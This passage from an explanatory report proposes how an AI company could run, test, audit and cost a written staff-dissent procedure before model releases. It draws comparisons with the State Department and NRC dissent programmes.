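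Outsiders can learn even less about the State Department's Dissent Channel. According to the Congressional Research Service, its messages are hard even to count because they are secret. The declassified messages the department has posted online are all at least 35 years old, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). An AI company that wants outsiders to believe its procedure works will have to publish some totals much sooner than that.

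### Signs of failure

Some patterns should worry a board even if the forecasts score well. Each can have an innocent explanation, so the table includes a way to check each one.

| Sign | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous forms | A clearly safe release, similar evidence, fear, or members who compared answers | Ask what each member saw, and look for shared wording |
| Views filed after the announcement | Late evidence, a deadline that was too short, or someone completing the file for show | Compare the dates on the forms, the decision and the announcement |
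| Identical replies | Several people raised the same problem, or nobody read the objections | Shuffle the replies and ask an outsider to match them to the objections |
| The same few dissenters | They have the riskiest areas to test, they oppose every release, or everyone else has given up | Count how many of their factual claims proved right |

One unanimous approval is weak evidence that the procedure is failing. If each panelist has the 10% chance of mistakenly objecting assumed earlier, a panel of 12 would unanimously approve a safe release 28% of the time. Five unanimous approvals in a row would happen only 0.2% of the time, so the company should find out why if it sees them.

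Someone who dissents often may be right to. If the engineer who tests payments objects to four releases in a row and is right about the facts in three of them, the company has a problem with payments. Removing her from the panel would reduce the number of dissents but lead to worse release decisions.

### A test on minor releases

Harrison recommended that the NRC pilot its revised procedures and refine them before making them permanent. An AI company could also run a comparison on minor releases, such as a small update or a new tool for an existing model, while keeping the full procedure for every major release.

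The company would pair similar minor releases and toss a coin to decide which one gets the full procedure. For the other, the panel would meet first and fill in the forms afterwards but before the launch, so that anything serious the meeting missed could still reach the decision-maker in time. A coin toss takes more effort than alternating, but it stops a team from holding back an awkward update until a turn without the full procedure.

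The main result would be the number of important new facts that had come out by the end of the meeting. Two engineers who don't know which method each panel used would decide which facts count.

With ten pairs, the full procedure would need to find more facts than the other method in at least nine to be convincing. If the two methods were equally good, the full procedure would win nine or more pairs about 1% of the time and eight or more 5.5% of the time, ignoring ties. Because the test is small, even a procedure that is better in 80% of pairs would win nine or more only 38% of the time, so a disappointing result wouldn't prove that written views are useless.

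The test may also underestimate the value of writing first, because a minor release puts less pressure on people than a major launch. And people who have done one premortem may keep thinking that way in ordinary meetings, which would make the two methods look more alike.

A quicker test uses a release from last year whose problems are now known. Employees who didn't work on it are put in groups, and each member receives a different part of the original evidence, as in the hidden-profile experiments. Half the groups write down their concerns before talking and half start talking straight away. The company then counts how many of the known problems each group finds. This takes an afternoon and gives the company a known answer to check against, but it doesn't recreate the pressure of a launch date or a boss.

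### Who should audit it

Someone other than the facilitator should audit the procedure, because the audit has to check the facilitator's summaries. The auditor could be an internal auditor who reports to the board or an outside assessor with access to staff. Anthropic's yearly outside review could also cover written staff views if the company added them to its policy.

The auditor would follow a sample of objections from the original form to the facilitator's summary, the reply and any condition the decision-maker promised. It would be a serious finding if "the filter fails on weapons questions" in the form became "some concerns about filtering" in the summary. Staff should know in advance that an auditor may read their forms, and the auditor should keep their names from management.

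A special panel at the NRC once reviewed the agency's dissent programme by reading several years of case files, studying other agencies' programmes and interviewing senior managers. An AI company's auditor should also interview dissenters, people who have never dissented, and former employees.

### What it costs

The table gives a rough estimate of the hours needed for one release with a panel of 12. The hours are guesses, except those that follow from the form and meeting described earlier, and a company should replace them with figures from its own records.

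| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| 12 members read the evidence, two hours each | 24 |
| They fill in the form, 45 minutes each | 9 |
| 48 other staff answer the single question, five minutes each | 4 |
| The facilitator prepares, summarises and follows up | 20 |
| Members check the facilitator's wording, ten minutes each | 2 |
| 14 people attend a 90-minute meeting | 21 |
| Engineers check two factual claims, one day each | 16 |
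| The decision-maker answers three objections, 30 minutes each | 1.5 |
| The company scores the forecasts and reviews the case after 90 days | 6 |
| Total | 103.5 |

At $300 an hour, this comes to about $31,000 per release. Six releases a year would take about 620 hours, or a third of one full-time job. For comparison, the NRC in 2010 assigned one and a half full-time staff to run its two procedures, not counting the time of people who wrote, reviewed or ruled on objections.

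The staff time would pay for itself if the procedure prevented one $100 million incident in about 3,200 releases. Delays cost much more. If one release in three has to wait for a five-day check that costs $3 million, the average cost rises to about $1 million per release, and the procedure would have to prevent one such incident in roughly every 100 releases. If the risk of an incident without the procedure is 2.5% per release, it would need to stop about two incidents in five, which would be hard to achieve.

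The company can avoid most of this delay by collecting the views early. Tern 4's forms are due on 1 May and the launch is planned for 12 May, so if the meeting takes place promptly, engineers can spend five working days checking the payment controls without postponing the launch.
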